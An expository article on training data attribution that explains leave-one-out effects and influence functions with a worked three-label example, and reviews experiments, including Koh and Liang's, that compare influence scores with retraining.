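# Estimating the influence of a training example: influence functions and decompositions of a model's output

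## The question and a three-point example

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the individual examples it learned from. A spam filter, for instance, learns from thousands of emails that people have marked as spam or genuine. When it flags a new message, an attribution method gives each of those emails a number for its influence on the decision. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, describes this as dividing credit and blame for a model's behaviour among its training data.

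Engineers want such numbers for debugging, since a bad prediction is often caused by a few mislabelled examples. Creators want them too. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) argues that people whose writing goes into language models (the systems behind chatbots) have little control over that use and earn little from it, and that users of those models may plagiarise without knowing it. Attribution could in theory help with both problems, but Wührl and colleagues consider it largely unsolved.

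Two questions run through all this work, and in ordinary speech they sound like the same one:

- What would change if this example counted slightly more?
- How much of this output is due to this example?

The answer to "what would change?" is a rate, the change in output per unit of extra weight on the example, and the rates for different examples need not add up to any particular total. The answer to "how much is due to it?" is a share, so the shares of all the examples must add up to the total. *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2023) states this requirement as an axiom called efficiency, which says that for any model and any test input, the numbers given to the training examples must sum to the model's prediction. A set of contributions that meets such a requirement is a *decomposition*. Some decompositions sum to the output itself, and others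 to the difference between the output and a stated starting point.

The difference matters most when money depends on the answer. *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying musicians whose recordings train a music generator a fixed fee plus a royalty proportional to an attribution score for the musician's whole catalogue. It checks the scores against what happens when the generator trains without that catalogue. It also notes that two creators with similar styles add less value together than two with distinct styles. Removing either one of a similar pair therefore changes little, because the other is still there. A platform that paid strictly by the effect of removing each catalogue would pay both creators little, even if losing both would deprive it of a style it badly needed.

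In their experiments, two attribution methods could rank the creators similarly but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude. This difference doesn't matter to an engineer looking for the ten most important examples, but it is a serious problem for anyone using the scores to decide how much to pay each creator. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which proposes one such method, asks practitioners in its ethics statement to be careful about using these estimates to set compensation.

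*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) separates how much an example contributed to a model from how sensitive the finished model is to it, rather than separating rates from shares. The distinction is based on access. Someone who can rerun the training can measure contribution by leaving the example out. Someone who has only the finished model can only train it a little further, with and without the example, to see how much difference the example makes now. The distinction is useful, but contributions in this sense need not add up to any particular total.

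### What training does

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. A formula might predict the price of a house as *a* times the floor area plus *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two parameters. Large language models often have billions. Training means choosing the parameters so that the formula fits some data. Each item in the data is a *training example*, and the i-th is written z_i. In the simplest case, an example pairs an input (the floor area) with a *label* (the sale price). The example's *residual* is the label minus the model's prediction. If a house sold for 300,000 and the formula predicts 280,000, the residual is 20,000.

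The *loss* on an example measures how badly the model does on it. A common choice is half the squared residual, where the half cancels a 2 in the derivative. Training adjusts the parameters to make the total loss small, usually by *gradient descent*. The *gradient* is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent starts from some initial parameters, computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats until the loss stops falling or the training budget runs out.

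Training often also includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, usually proportional to their squares, that pulls every parameter towards zero. Without it or something like it, a model with many parameters can fit chance patterns in its data too closely. *Retraining* means running the whole procedure again from the start, typically on changed data.

The first step in attribution is to choose which number about the model to explain. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, call this number the *target function*. It could be the prediction for one input, the loss on a test input, or the log-probability that a language model gives to a sentence. The choice matters because the same training example can raise one target function and lower another. The *influence score* of a training example is the rate at which the target function changes as the weight on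 that example's loss increases.

### Leaving one example out

The plainest way to find out what an example did is to train again without it. The *leave-one-out effect* of z_i is

(target function of the model trained on everything) − (target function of the model trained on everything except z_i).

A positive effect means that the example raised the target function. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the idea to Cook and Weisberg's 1982 work on regression. They reverse the subtraction, taking the value without the example minus the value with it, because their target function is a loss and they want helpful examples to have positive effects. The sign convention varies between papers, so the order of subtraction is worth checking before interpreting a negative value.

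The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* explains the method with a street survey. You ask ten people what they earn, average their answers, then leave out each answer in turn and see how far the average moves. The chapter also applies the method to a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. This required training the model once on all 222 penguins in the training data, then 222 more times, each with a different penguin left out. Removing the most influential penguin changed the predicted probability by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

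Leave-one-out retraining works for any kind of model and involves no approximation. Researchers therefore often treat it as the ground truth for judging faster methods, as *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. A leave-one-out effect is the change from removing an example entirely, so strictly it is neither a rate nor a share. It is closer to the rate, because Deng and colleagues treat removal as a cut of 1/n in the example's weight, where the loss is an average over n examples, and the influence score as the basis of a first-order approximation to the effect of that cut.

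Computing a full set of leave-one-out effects is slow because it takes n + 1 trainings for n examples. If one training takes a day and there are 1,000 examples, *Influential Instances* estimates that the process would take almost three years. The trainings don't depend on each other, so running them in parallel shortens the wait, but the total amount of computation stays the same. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, call one retraining per example infeasible for language models. They used faster methods to score samples of five million sentences, which would have required training five million new language models if done by retraining.

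Neural networks start from random parameters and see their data in random order, so two trainings on identical data give somewhat different models, and that difference can easily hide the effect of removing one example. Averaging over repeated trainings helps, but according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trainings, so halving the error takes four times as many. Sindlinger and colleagues add that researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect even as an ideal, partly because of this randomness and partly because it can miss the effects that examples have as a group.

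### Three labels and one parameter

A model small enough to retrain by hand can illustrate the difference between effects and shares. The numbers in this example are calculated here, not taken from a paper.

The model has one parameter, t, and predicts t for every input. There are three training examples, with labels 1, 1 and 4. Training minimises half the sum of the squared residuals plus half of t squared:

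L(t) = ½(1 − t)² + ½(1 − t)² + ½(4 − t)² + ½t²

The last term is the weight decay. The derivative of L is (t − 1) + (t − 1) + (t − 4) + t = 4t − 6, which is zero at t = 6/4 = 1.5. Gradient descent approaches the same value. Starting from t = 0, where the derivative is −6, subtracting one tenth of the derivative at each step moves t to 0.6, then 0.96, then 1.176, and so on.

Without the penalty, the model would predict the average of the labels, 2. The penalty ½t² equals the loss on a fourth example with label 0, so the trained prediction is the average of 1, 1, 4 and 0, which is why its denominator is 4. The residuals are −1/2, −1/2 and 5/2.

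The target function here is the prediction itself. Retraining without the first example leaves labels 1 and 4, and the prediction becomes (1 + 4)/3 = 5/3. The first example's leave-one-out effect is therefore 3/2 − 5/3 = −1/6. The second example has the same label, so it has the same effect. Without the third example, the prediction falls to (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, so its effect is 3/2 − 2/3 = +5/6. In this model, each effect is one third of the example's residual, so the effect is negative when the example's label is below the prediction.

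The three effects sum to 1/2, but the prediction is 3/2. The totals differ because each effect comes from a retraining that keeps the other two examples and recomputes the average from them. Removing all three examples at once would lower the prediction to 0, a change of 3/2, but leave-one-out retraining removes only one at a time.

We can instead divide the prediction among the three examples. It equals (1 + 1 + 4)/4, a sum with one term for each label, so the obvious split gives each example its label divided by 4. The shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1, which sum to the prediction, 3/2.

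| Example | Label | Prediction without it | Leave-one-out effect | Label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 5/3 | −1/6 | 1/4 |
| z₂ | 1 | 5/3 | −1/6 | 1/4 |
| z₃ | 4 | 2/3 | +5/6 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The first example has a negative leave-one-out effect and a positive label share. Both are correct because they compare the trained model with different alternatives. The leave-one-out effect uses a model trained without the example, which predicts a higher value. The label share uses a model trained with the example's label set to 0. Changing that label from 1 to 0 and retraining lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 1.25, a drop of 1/4. The signs differ because the label of 1 is more than 0 but less than 1.5.

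The choice between the two measures would still matter a good deal to the people who own the examples. If the 1.5 were dollars of revenue, paying them by label share would distribute all of it. Under payment by leave-one-out effect, the owners of the first two examples would owe about 17 cents each, the owner of the third would receive about 83 cents, and a dollar would be left over.

The leave-one-out effect can also be zero while the share is substantial. If the labels were 1, 2 and 5, the model would predict 8/4 = 2, fitting the middle example perfectly, and without that example it would still predict 6/3 = 2. The middle example would therefore have no leave-one-out effect, even though its label share would be 1/2. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, describe the same situation with a regression curve. The curve passes through a training point A, close to a test point B,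 and retraining without A leaves the curve unchanged, so A has no leave-one-out effect on the error at B. They find this counterintuitive, since A and its two neighbours together support the prediction at B, and they take it as a reason to measure contributions from an explicit baseline. Zero correctly describes what would change without A, but it would be a mistake to read it as A's share.

Requiring the shares to add up to the prediction is not enough to determine each example's share, either. Giving each of the three original examples 1/2 also makes 3/2, but it ignores the labels. The split by labels is better justified because each term depends on its own label. Raising a label by 1 raises the prediction by 1/4, whatever the other labels are. This holds because the trained prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. A neural network's prediction generally isn't, so a method for dividing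 the network's output has to use a different sum.

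## Influence functions: the effect of reweighting one example

Influence functions avoid the retraining that leave-one-out effects require. They calculate each example's influence score from a single trained model, by taking a derivative.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few bad data points can distort an estimate. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studies what is "essentially the first derivative" of that function. Suppose a tiny fraction of the data moves to some value x. The average shifts in proportion to the distance between x and the old average, so a single extreme value can change it by any amount. The median shifts by the same small amount however far x lies above it.

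Regression analysts had the more practical problem of finding the data points that a fitted model depended on most. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, showed how to compute from the full fit alone what the fit would be without any one point, so checking n deletions no longer took n more regressions. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, wrote of a "bewilderingly large number" of similar measures and concluded that three, along with some graphs, were enough. Cook (1986) suggested that Hampel's curve, which depends on the true distribution behind the data, might hinder such diagnostics more than it helped. Machine learning researchers use a version that puts weights on the actual training examples.

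Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method to machine learning. Two obstacles had prevented its use there. It needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large models, and its theory assumes smooth, convex losses (a convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck). The formula they used is still standard, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) starts from it.

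### Deriving the formula

Let θ stand for all the model's parameters, ℓ_i(θ) for the loss on example z_i, and L(θ) for the total training loss, including any weight decay. Training has found the parameters θ̂ at which L is smallest. Now add extra weight w to one example, so that training minimises

L(θ) + w ℓ_i(θ)

and call the new minimum θ(w). With w = 0 nothing has changed. With w = −1 the added term cancels the example's own loss, which removes the example entirely. The influence score is the slope of the target function at w = 0.

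At a smooth minimum the gradient is zero. Writing ∇ for the gradient, this means that

∇L(θ(w)) + w ∇ℓ_i(θ(w)) = 0.

The equation holds for every small w, so we can differentiate it with respect to w. As w changes, the parameters move at the rate θ′(w), and the gradient of L changes by the Hessian times that movement. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how strongly the loss curves in each direction. The product rule splits the derivative of the second term into ∇ℓ_i and a piece that still carries a factor of w. At w = 0 that piece vanishes, which leaves

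H θ′(0) + ∇ℓ_i(θ̂) = 0.

Solving for the change in the parameters gives

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂).

Here H⁻¹ is the inverse of H, and multiplying by it does the job that dividing by H would do if there were only one parameter. The target function f depends on w only through the parameters, so the chain rule finishes the derivation:

influence score of z_i = −∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ̂).

In the three-point example, the target function is the prediction t itself, so its derivative is 1. The derivative of the training loss is 4t − 6, so the second derivative H is 4. The derivative of an example's half squared residual is t − y, where y is the example's label, and at the trained value this is 1.5 − y. The score is therefore (y − 1.5)/4, which is −1/8 for each example labelled 1 and +5/8 for the example labelled 4.

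### What each factor does

The gradient of the example's loss, ∇ℓ_i, measures how sensitive that loss is to small changes in the parameters after training. With squared loss, the gradient grows with the residual. Koh and Liang point out that in logistic regression, examples with a high training loss also get more influence, so outliers can dominate the parameters.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the rest of the data limits one example's effect. Where the loss curves steeply, a small change in the parameters would raise the loss on many other examples, so one example can't shift the parameters far. If the three-point dataset had ten copies of each example and we used ten times the weight decay, the prediction would still be 1.5, but H would be 40 and each copy's score would be a tenth as large.

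The target function's gradient, ∇f, measures how much the quantity of interest changes with the parameters. If it is zero, every training example scores zero. This would happen in the three-point example if the target function were the squared error on a test input whose true label is 1.5. The model already predicts 1.5, so a tiny change in its prediction has no first-order effect on the error.

The inverse Hessian can change the sign of a score as well as its size. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then used one test image of a 7 to compare the full formula with versions that left out a factor. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help the model classify the test image and every training 1 appeared to hurt. This was an artefact of the pixel values, which are never negative, so any two images overlap to some extent. The full formula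 identified many harmful 7s. Leaving out the training-loss factor instead made many examples with near-zero influence look influential.

The derivation holds only if the derivatives exist, training has reached a minimum, and H is *positive definite*, meaning the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss is flat in some direction, the minimum isn't unique and H has no inverse. Neural networks usually violate at least one of these conditions.

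Computing H⁻¹ directly takes on the order of p³ operations for p parameters, which is infeasible when p is in the millions. Koh and Liang avoided this by solving H s = ∇f for the vector s, once per target function. Each example's score is then −s · ∇ℓ_i, which takes one gradient and one dot product to compute. Solving for s requires only products of H with vectors, which can be computed without forming H. Language models are so large that this method needs further approximations of the curvature.

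### Signs and scales

Giving an example more weight moves the model towards fitting it, but the sign of the example's score depends on the target function. If the target is half the squared error on a test input whose true label is 2, its derivative at t = 1.5 is −1/2, and the three scores become +1/16, +1/16 and −5/16. More weight on an example labelled 1 raises the test loss, and more weight on the example labelled 4 lowers it. When the target is a test loss, a positive score therefore marks a harmful example and a negative score a helpful one, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

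Some researchers, including Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, define the score as the effect of reducing an example's weight, which reverses every sign. Under their convention, the examples labelled 1 would score +1/8, because reducing the weight of one of them raises the prediction.

The scale also depends on whether the loss is a total or an average. The derivation above uses the total loss, so removing an example means w = −1. Koh and Liang use the average loss over n examples, so removal changes the weight by −1/n. Their Hessian is n times smaller and their scores are n times larger. In the three-point example the average Hessian is 4/3, so an example labelled 1 would score −3/8, and dividing by n = 3 brings this back to −1/8. Once the average-loss scores are divided by n, both conventions predict the same effect of removal.

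### From a small change to full removal

Removing an example is more than a small change in its weight. In the three-point dataset, the leave-one-out effects are all somewhat larger in absolute value than the scores.

| Example | Label | Residual | Influence score | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | −1/2 | −1/8 | −1/6 |
| z₂ | 1 | −1/2 | −1/8 | −1/6 |
| z₃ | 4 | 5/2 | 5/8 | 5/6 |
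| Sum | 6 | 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

In a model with a single parameter, we can compute the trained prediction at every weight between the full model (w = 0) and the model without the example (w = −1). With extra weight w on an example labelled 1, the prediction is t(w) = (6 + w)/(4 + w). Its slope is −1/8 at w = 0 but −2/9 at w = −1. The slope steepens because taking weight off the example also reduces the curvature of the loss, so t moves more with each further change in weight. Extrapolating from the slope at w = 0 gives t = 1.625 after removal, but the true value is about 1.667.

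The size of the gap depends on the example's *leverage*, which is how far the model's prediction for an example moves when that example's own label rises by 1. In linear regression, leverage lies between 0 and 1, and it tends to be high for examples with unusual inputs, because few other examples constrain the model there. All three examples here have a leverage of 1/4. This is also the fraction of the total curvature that each one supplies, 1 unit out of 4. Removing an example leaves only 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 of the curvature, so the parameter moves 4/3 times as far as the score predicts:

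leave-one-out effect = influence score / (1 − leverage).

Dividing −1/8 by 3/4 gives −1/6, and dividing 5/8 by 3/4 gives 5/6.

The same correction is exact for predictions from any linear regression with squared loss. Let x be the example's input vector and h = x · H⁻¹x its leverage. The example contributes xxᵀ to the Hessian H, so removing it leaves H − xxᵀ. Because the loss is quadratic, the removal moves the parameters by exactly (H − xxᵀ)⁻¹ times the example's gradient. Since (H − xxᵀ)H⁻¹x = x − hx = (1 − h)x, multiplying x by (H − xxᵀ)⁻¹ gives H⁻¹x/(1 − h). The gradient is a multiple of x, so the parameters move 1/(1 − h) times as far as the influence function predicts.

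Cook used this identity in 1977 to measure how far the fitted parameters move when a point is deleted. His measure combines the point's leverage with its studentized residual, which is the residual divided by its standard error. Very different combinations of the two can give the same value. For example, a point with a leverage of 0.9 and a studentized residual of 1 has the same impact on the fit as one with a leverage of 0.25 and a studentized residual of 5.196. In a dataset relating total employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables, the year with the greatest impact was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War. An analyst looking at either quantity alone would have missed 1951, because 1956 had the largest studentized residual and 1962 had the highest leverage.

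### Rescaled influence functions and the Newton step

Outside linear regression, the correction is only approximate, but it still helps. Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply each score by 1/(1 − h), using a version of leverage suited to the model, and call the result a *rescaled influence function*. In logistic regression, this leverage also depends on how uncertain the model's prediction is for that example. Calculating it takes one extra multiplication by H⁻¹ per example and no new matrix inversion.

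The factor 1/(1 − h) is at least 1, which is why plain influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removal in models like these. The leverages of all the examples sum to at most the number of parameters, so the correction is small when examples far outnumber parameters and can be large otherwise.

Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions on fixed features of images, emails and sound recordings, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, and retrained. The plain estimates typically underestimated the actual changes, while the rescaled estimates were mostly close, though less reliably on the sound recordings. The two methods agreed when there were many examples per feature or when weight decay was strong. They also added a mislabelled image to the training set, such as a car labelled as a truck, and estimated how removing it would change the model's output for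 that same image. The plain estimates were again too small, so a search for planted images that relied on them would be more likely to miss one.

If most examples have similar leverage, the plain scores are all too small by about the same factor and still rank the examples correctly. This is probably why they have often correlated well with the results of retraining even when their sizes were wrong. But on a dataset of cat and dog images, the rescaled method ranked the removed sets correctly and the plain method did not.

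For a single example, the rescaled estimate equals one *Newton step* on the loss without z_i, starting from the trained parameters. Newton's method approximates a loss by a quadratic with the same gradient and curvature, then moves to the minimum of that quadratic. The step uses the curvature of the remaining data, whereas the influence function uses the curvature of all the data. Removing an example labelled 1 moves the parameter from 1.5 to 1.5 + (1/2)/3 = 5/3, which is exact because the loss on the three remaining points is quadratic.

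In logistic regression the curvature changes as the parameters move, so a Newton step has some error too. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived the size of the error for both methods, given n examples with d normally distributed features and d much smaller than √n. When one randomly chosen example is removed, the typical error in the parameters is of order d/n² for the Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for the influence function, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both errors shrink quickly as the dataset grows, but the influence function's is larger by a factor of roughly √d, or about 10 for a model with 100 features.

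Earlier guarantees couldn't explain this gap because they required the loss to have strong curvature everywhere. In logistic regression, the curvature shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow. Weight decay keeps the curvature above a minimum, but in practice that minimum is so small that the resulting error bounds are enormous. The new analysis needs the curvature to be well behaved only around the Newton step. The result covers convex models, and Rubinstein and Hopkins cautiously suggest that similar scaling might hold for deeper models.

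### Why the scores can't be shares

Rescaling makes influence functions better at predicting removals, but it doesn't turn them into a division of the output. To see why, add up the plain scores of all the training examples. The target function's gradient and the inverse Hessian are the same for every example, so they come outside the sum:

sum of scores = −∇f(θ̂) · H⁻¹ (∇ℓ₁(θ̂) + ... + ∇ℓ_n(θ̂)).

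Without weight decay, the training loss is the sum of the example losses, so the bracket contains the gradient of the training loss at its minimum, which is zero. The scores therefore sum to zero for any target function.

The sum represents the effect of giving every example the same extra weight, which multiplies the whole loss by a constant. This doesn't move the loss's lowest point, so the target function doesn't change.

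If the three-point example had no weight decay, the prediction would be 2, the Hessian would be 3, and the scores would be −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3. These scores sum to zero, so multiplying them by a constant can't turn them into shares of the prediction, which would have to sum to 2.

With weight decay, the scores summed to 3/8. The weight decay acts like a fourth example with label 0, whose score would be (0 − 1.5)/4 = −3/8, and including it brings the total back to zero. The 3/8 therefore only offsets the penalty's effect and does not bring the sum closer to explaining the prediction of 3/2. It goes to zero as the penalty does.

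The scores also depend on where the penalty goes. Koh and Liang include it in the example losses, so in the three-point example each loss would contain a third of it. The scores would then be −1/4, −1/4 and +1/2, which again sum to zero. The trained model is the same, but the scores of the examples labelled 1 are now twice as large, because adding weight to one of them also adds weight to part of the penalty.

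### Examples the model already fits

If an example's gradient is zero at the trained parameters, the formula gives it an influence score of zero for every target function, even if the example changed the parameters substantially earlier in training.

The trained prediction for the labels 1, 2 and 5 was 2, so the middle example fits perfectly and its score is zero. At the start of training, however, when t = 0, the gradient of the whole loss is −8, and the middle example contributes −2 of that, or a quarter of the first step. It continues to push t upwards, though less strongly as t approaches 2. The score doesn't reflect this effect because it uses only the gradients at the end of training.

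This example's leave-one-out effect was also zero. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole loss and the gradient of this example's loss are both zero, so the gradient of the rest of the loss must be zero too. In any convex problem with a single minimum, retraining without such an example would therefore lead to the same parameters.

Classifiers can have many training examples with near-zero gradients. In logistic regression, the size of an example's gradient is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. If the model gives 99.9% to the correct label, the gradient is a thousandth of what it would be if the model were certain of the wrong one. The example's influence score is then tiny too, even if thousands of such examples together determined most of what the model learned. To give them credit for that, a method has to take into account the course of training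 as well as the final model.

### The 2017 experiments

Koh and Liang showed several uses for the scores, including finding mislabelled data. They flipped the spam label on a random 10% of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking emails one by one and correcting any flipped label. To choose the order, they scored each email using its own loss as the target function. The score estimates how much that loss would rise if the model had not trained on the email. Starting with the highest scores repaired the dataset faster than starting with the highest training losses, and much faster than checking at random. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different labels flipped.

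With squared loss, an example's score on its own loss is minus its squared residual times its leverage. In the three-point example this gives −1/16, −1/16 and −25/16, so the label of 4 stands out. Ranking by loss would also single it out, because all three leverages are equal. In a set of emails the leverages differ, so ranking by this score favours emails that are both badly fitted and unusual. A person still has to check them, since an unusual email may be labelled correctly.

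In a second experiment, Koh and Liang looked for the cause of a model's errors. The model was a logistic regression that predicted whether a diabetic patient would return to hospital, and the data covered about 20,000 patients. Only 24 of them were children under ten, and 3 of those had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving 4 in the training data, 3 of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. Its parameters didn't reveal the reason, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. The influence scores did reveal it, because for a randomly chosen child that the model misclassified, the 4 training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

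They also compared two image classifiers at telling dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. One was Inception v3, then among the best image networks, with only its top layer trained on this task. The other was a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that here compared images by the distance between their pixels. Both correctly classified a test picture of a fish, but for different reasons. For the support vector machine, influence fell off with pixel distance, and among nearby training images, fish mostly helped the classification while dogs mostly hurt it. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful images showed that it had picked up the distinctive look of clownfish, and some pictures of dogs were also among the most helpful. This example illustrates how the models differ, but a single test image can't show how common the difference is.

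A variant of the formula estimates the effect of changing an example's input instead of its weight. Koh and Liang used it to design changes to training images that were too slight to see. They separately attacked each of the 591 test images that Inception had classified correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to make the model misclassify the targeted test image in 335 cases, and altering ten was enough in all but one.

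They also compared the scores with the results of retraining, because these uses require the scores to be reasonably accurate. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, they chose a test image that the model misclassified and the 500 training images with the largest scores for it. Removing those images one at a time and retraining changed the loss on the test image by close to the predicted amount.

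A support vector machine was a harder case because its loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. The loss is linear on either side of the corner, so the plain calculation included almost no curvature and greatly overestimated the effects of removal, which it usually underestimates. Rounding the corner very slightly, only to calculate the scores, raised their correlation with the results of retraining to 0.95.

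The last test used a small convolutional neural network with 2,616 parameters. Training had not fully converged and the Hessian was not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added a small constant to its diagonal (damping). For the 100 most influential training images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was high, at 0.86, but correlation doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size. They retrained the finished network for 30,000 more steps, so they tested how this particular network responds to losing an example. Retraining from random parameters is a different test, and Zhu and Cangelosi cite later studies in which influence functions often disagreed with full retraining of neural networks.

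## What influence functions measure in neural networks

The derivation of the influence score assumed that the training loss has a single lowest point, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian there is invertible. All three assumptions usually fail for neural networks.

A network with more parameters than training examples can typically fit its data in many ways, so the lowest point of the loss isn't unique. Engineers also tend to stop training early, to save computation or avoid overfitting. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes, the final parameters are then neither optimal nor stationary, meaning that the gradient of the training loss isn't zero, so the derivation fails at its first equation. Finally, the loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. Flat directions leave the Hessian without an inverse. Directions that curve downwards are arguably worse,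 because the formula still returns a number but locates a high point of the loss along those directions instead of a low one.

Researchers usually make two repairs. They add damping, a small constant λ on the Hessian's diagonal, as Koh and Liang did for their convolutional network. They also replace the Hessian with the *Gauss–Newton Hessian*,

G = J₁ᵀ C₁ J₁ + ... + J_nᵀ C_n J_n.

Here J_j contains the derivatives of the network's outputs for example z_j with respect to the parameters, and C_j contains the second derivatives of that example's loss with respect to those outputs. G leaves out the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as with squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), G has no negative curvature, and the damping adds positive curvature in the flat directions. With these changes the formula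 gives a score for any network, but the derivation no longer guarantees that the score predicts the effect of retraining.

### Early tests against retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with the results of retraining on networks of increasing size. The smallest networks classified irises by species, and their exact Hessians were feasible to compute. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between the scores and the changes measured by retraining was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse.

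For networks trained on handwritten digits with weight decay, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 in a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.24 in ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. The correlation also depended on the test image. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, it was 0.83 for the image with the highest loss but 0.28 for one with a median loss. Weight decay did not always raise the correlation. For a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was 0.79 without weight decay and 0.67 with it.

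The largest test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But the retraining results were doubtful too. When Basu and colleagues trained the same network for two more passes through all the data, without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

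Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the disagreement with the earlier work to its lack of statistical tests. On larger datasets they too saw the correlations fall sharply as networks grew, but they suspected that the retraining procedure was the cause. When they removed an image from a digit classifier's training data and resumed training, the test loss jumped, which suggested that the model had left the minimum where they had calculated the scores. They also found that rank correlation can mislead. Two of their networks had a rank correlation of 0.85, but the estimates matched the actual changes well in one and deviated considerably in the other.

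### Five differences between a score and a retraining

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the discrepancy between retraining from scratch and the computed influence score into five parts to find its sources. The paper uses a sequence of procedures that starts with retraining and ends with the computed score, changing one thing at each step.

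The *warm-start gap* is the difference between the results of retraining from the original starting parameters and retraining from the finished ones. When the loss has a single minimum, both reach the same parameters. Otherwise they may not. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, which both start at 0, and there is no weight decay. One example has the label 1, and the model predicts a for it. Another has the label 3, and the model predicts a + b. Training fits both examples, with a = 1 and b = 2. If we delete the second example and retrain from scratch, a rises to 1 but b stays at 0, so the prediction for the deleted example falls from 3 to 1. If we continue from the finished parameters instead, the model already fits the remaining example, so the prediction stays at 3. The influence score is also zero here, because the deleted example had no residual, so it matches the warm-start result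 but misses the drop from 3 to 1 caused by retraining from scratch.

The *proximity gap* comes from damping. Adding λ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as penalising the squared distance between the new parameters and the old ones. In the three-point example, a damping of 1 would raise the curvature from 4 to 5 and shrink the score of an example labelled 1 from −1/8 to −1/10. An unnoticed difference in damping can therefore change the results of a comparison. Koh and Liang reported that one algorithm for solving the linear system was more accurate than another, and Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping strength for each.

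The *non-convergence gap* arises when training stopped early. Suppose gradient descent on the three-point loss had stopped after three steps, at t = 1.176. If we delete an example labelled 1 and resume training until it converges, the prediction rises to 1.667, an increase of 0.491. But resuming training on all the data would have raised it to 1.5, so 0.324 of that increase comes from the extra training. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of extra training as a nuisance, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect.

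The last two parts are ordinary approximation errors. *Linearisation error* comes from extrapolating a slope to full removal of the training example, and *solver error* comes from solving the linear system only approximately.

To measure the parts, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples from each dataset, one at a time, and ran every procedure in the chain. They then averaged the distance between the outputs of neighbouring models on the training data. The table gives some of the results. The outputs have different scales, so the numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows.

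| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
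| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The first three parts account for most of the disagreement across the tasks, although the proximity gap was tiny in a few cases. Even in the transformer, where the linearisation and solver errors were largest, each was less than a fifth of the smallest gap. Better solvers would therefore do little to bring the scores closer to the results of retraining.

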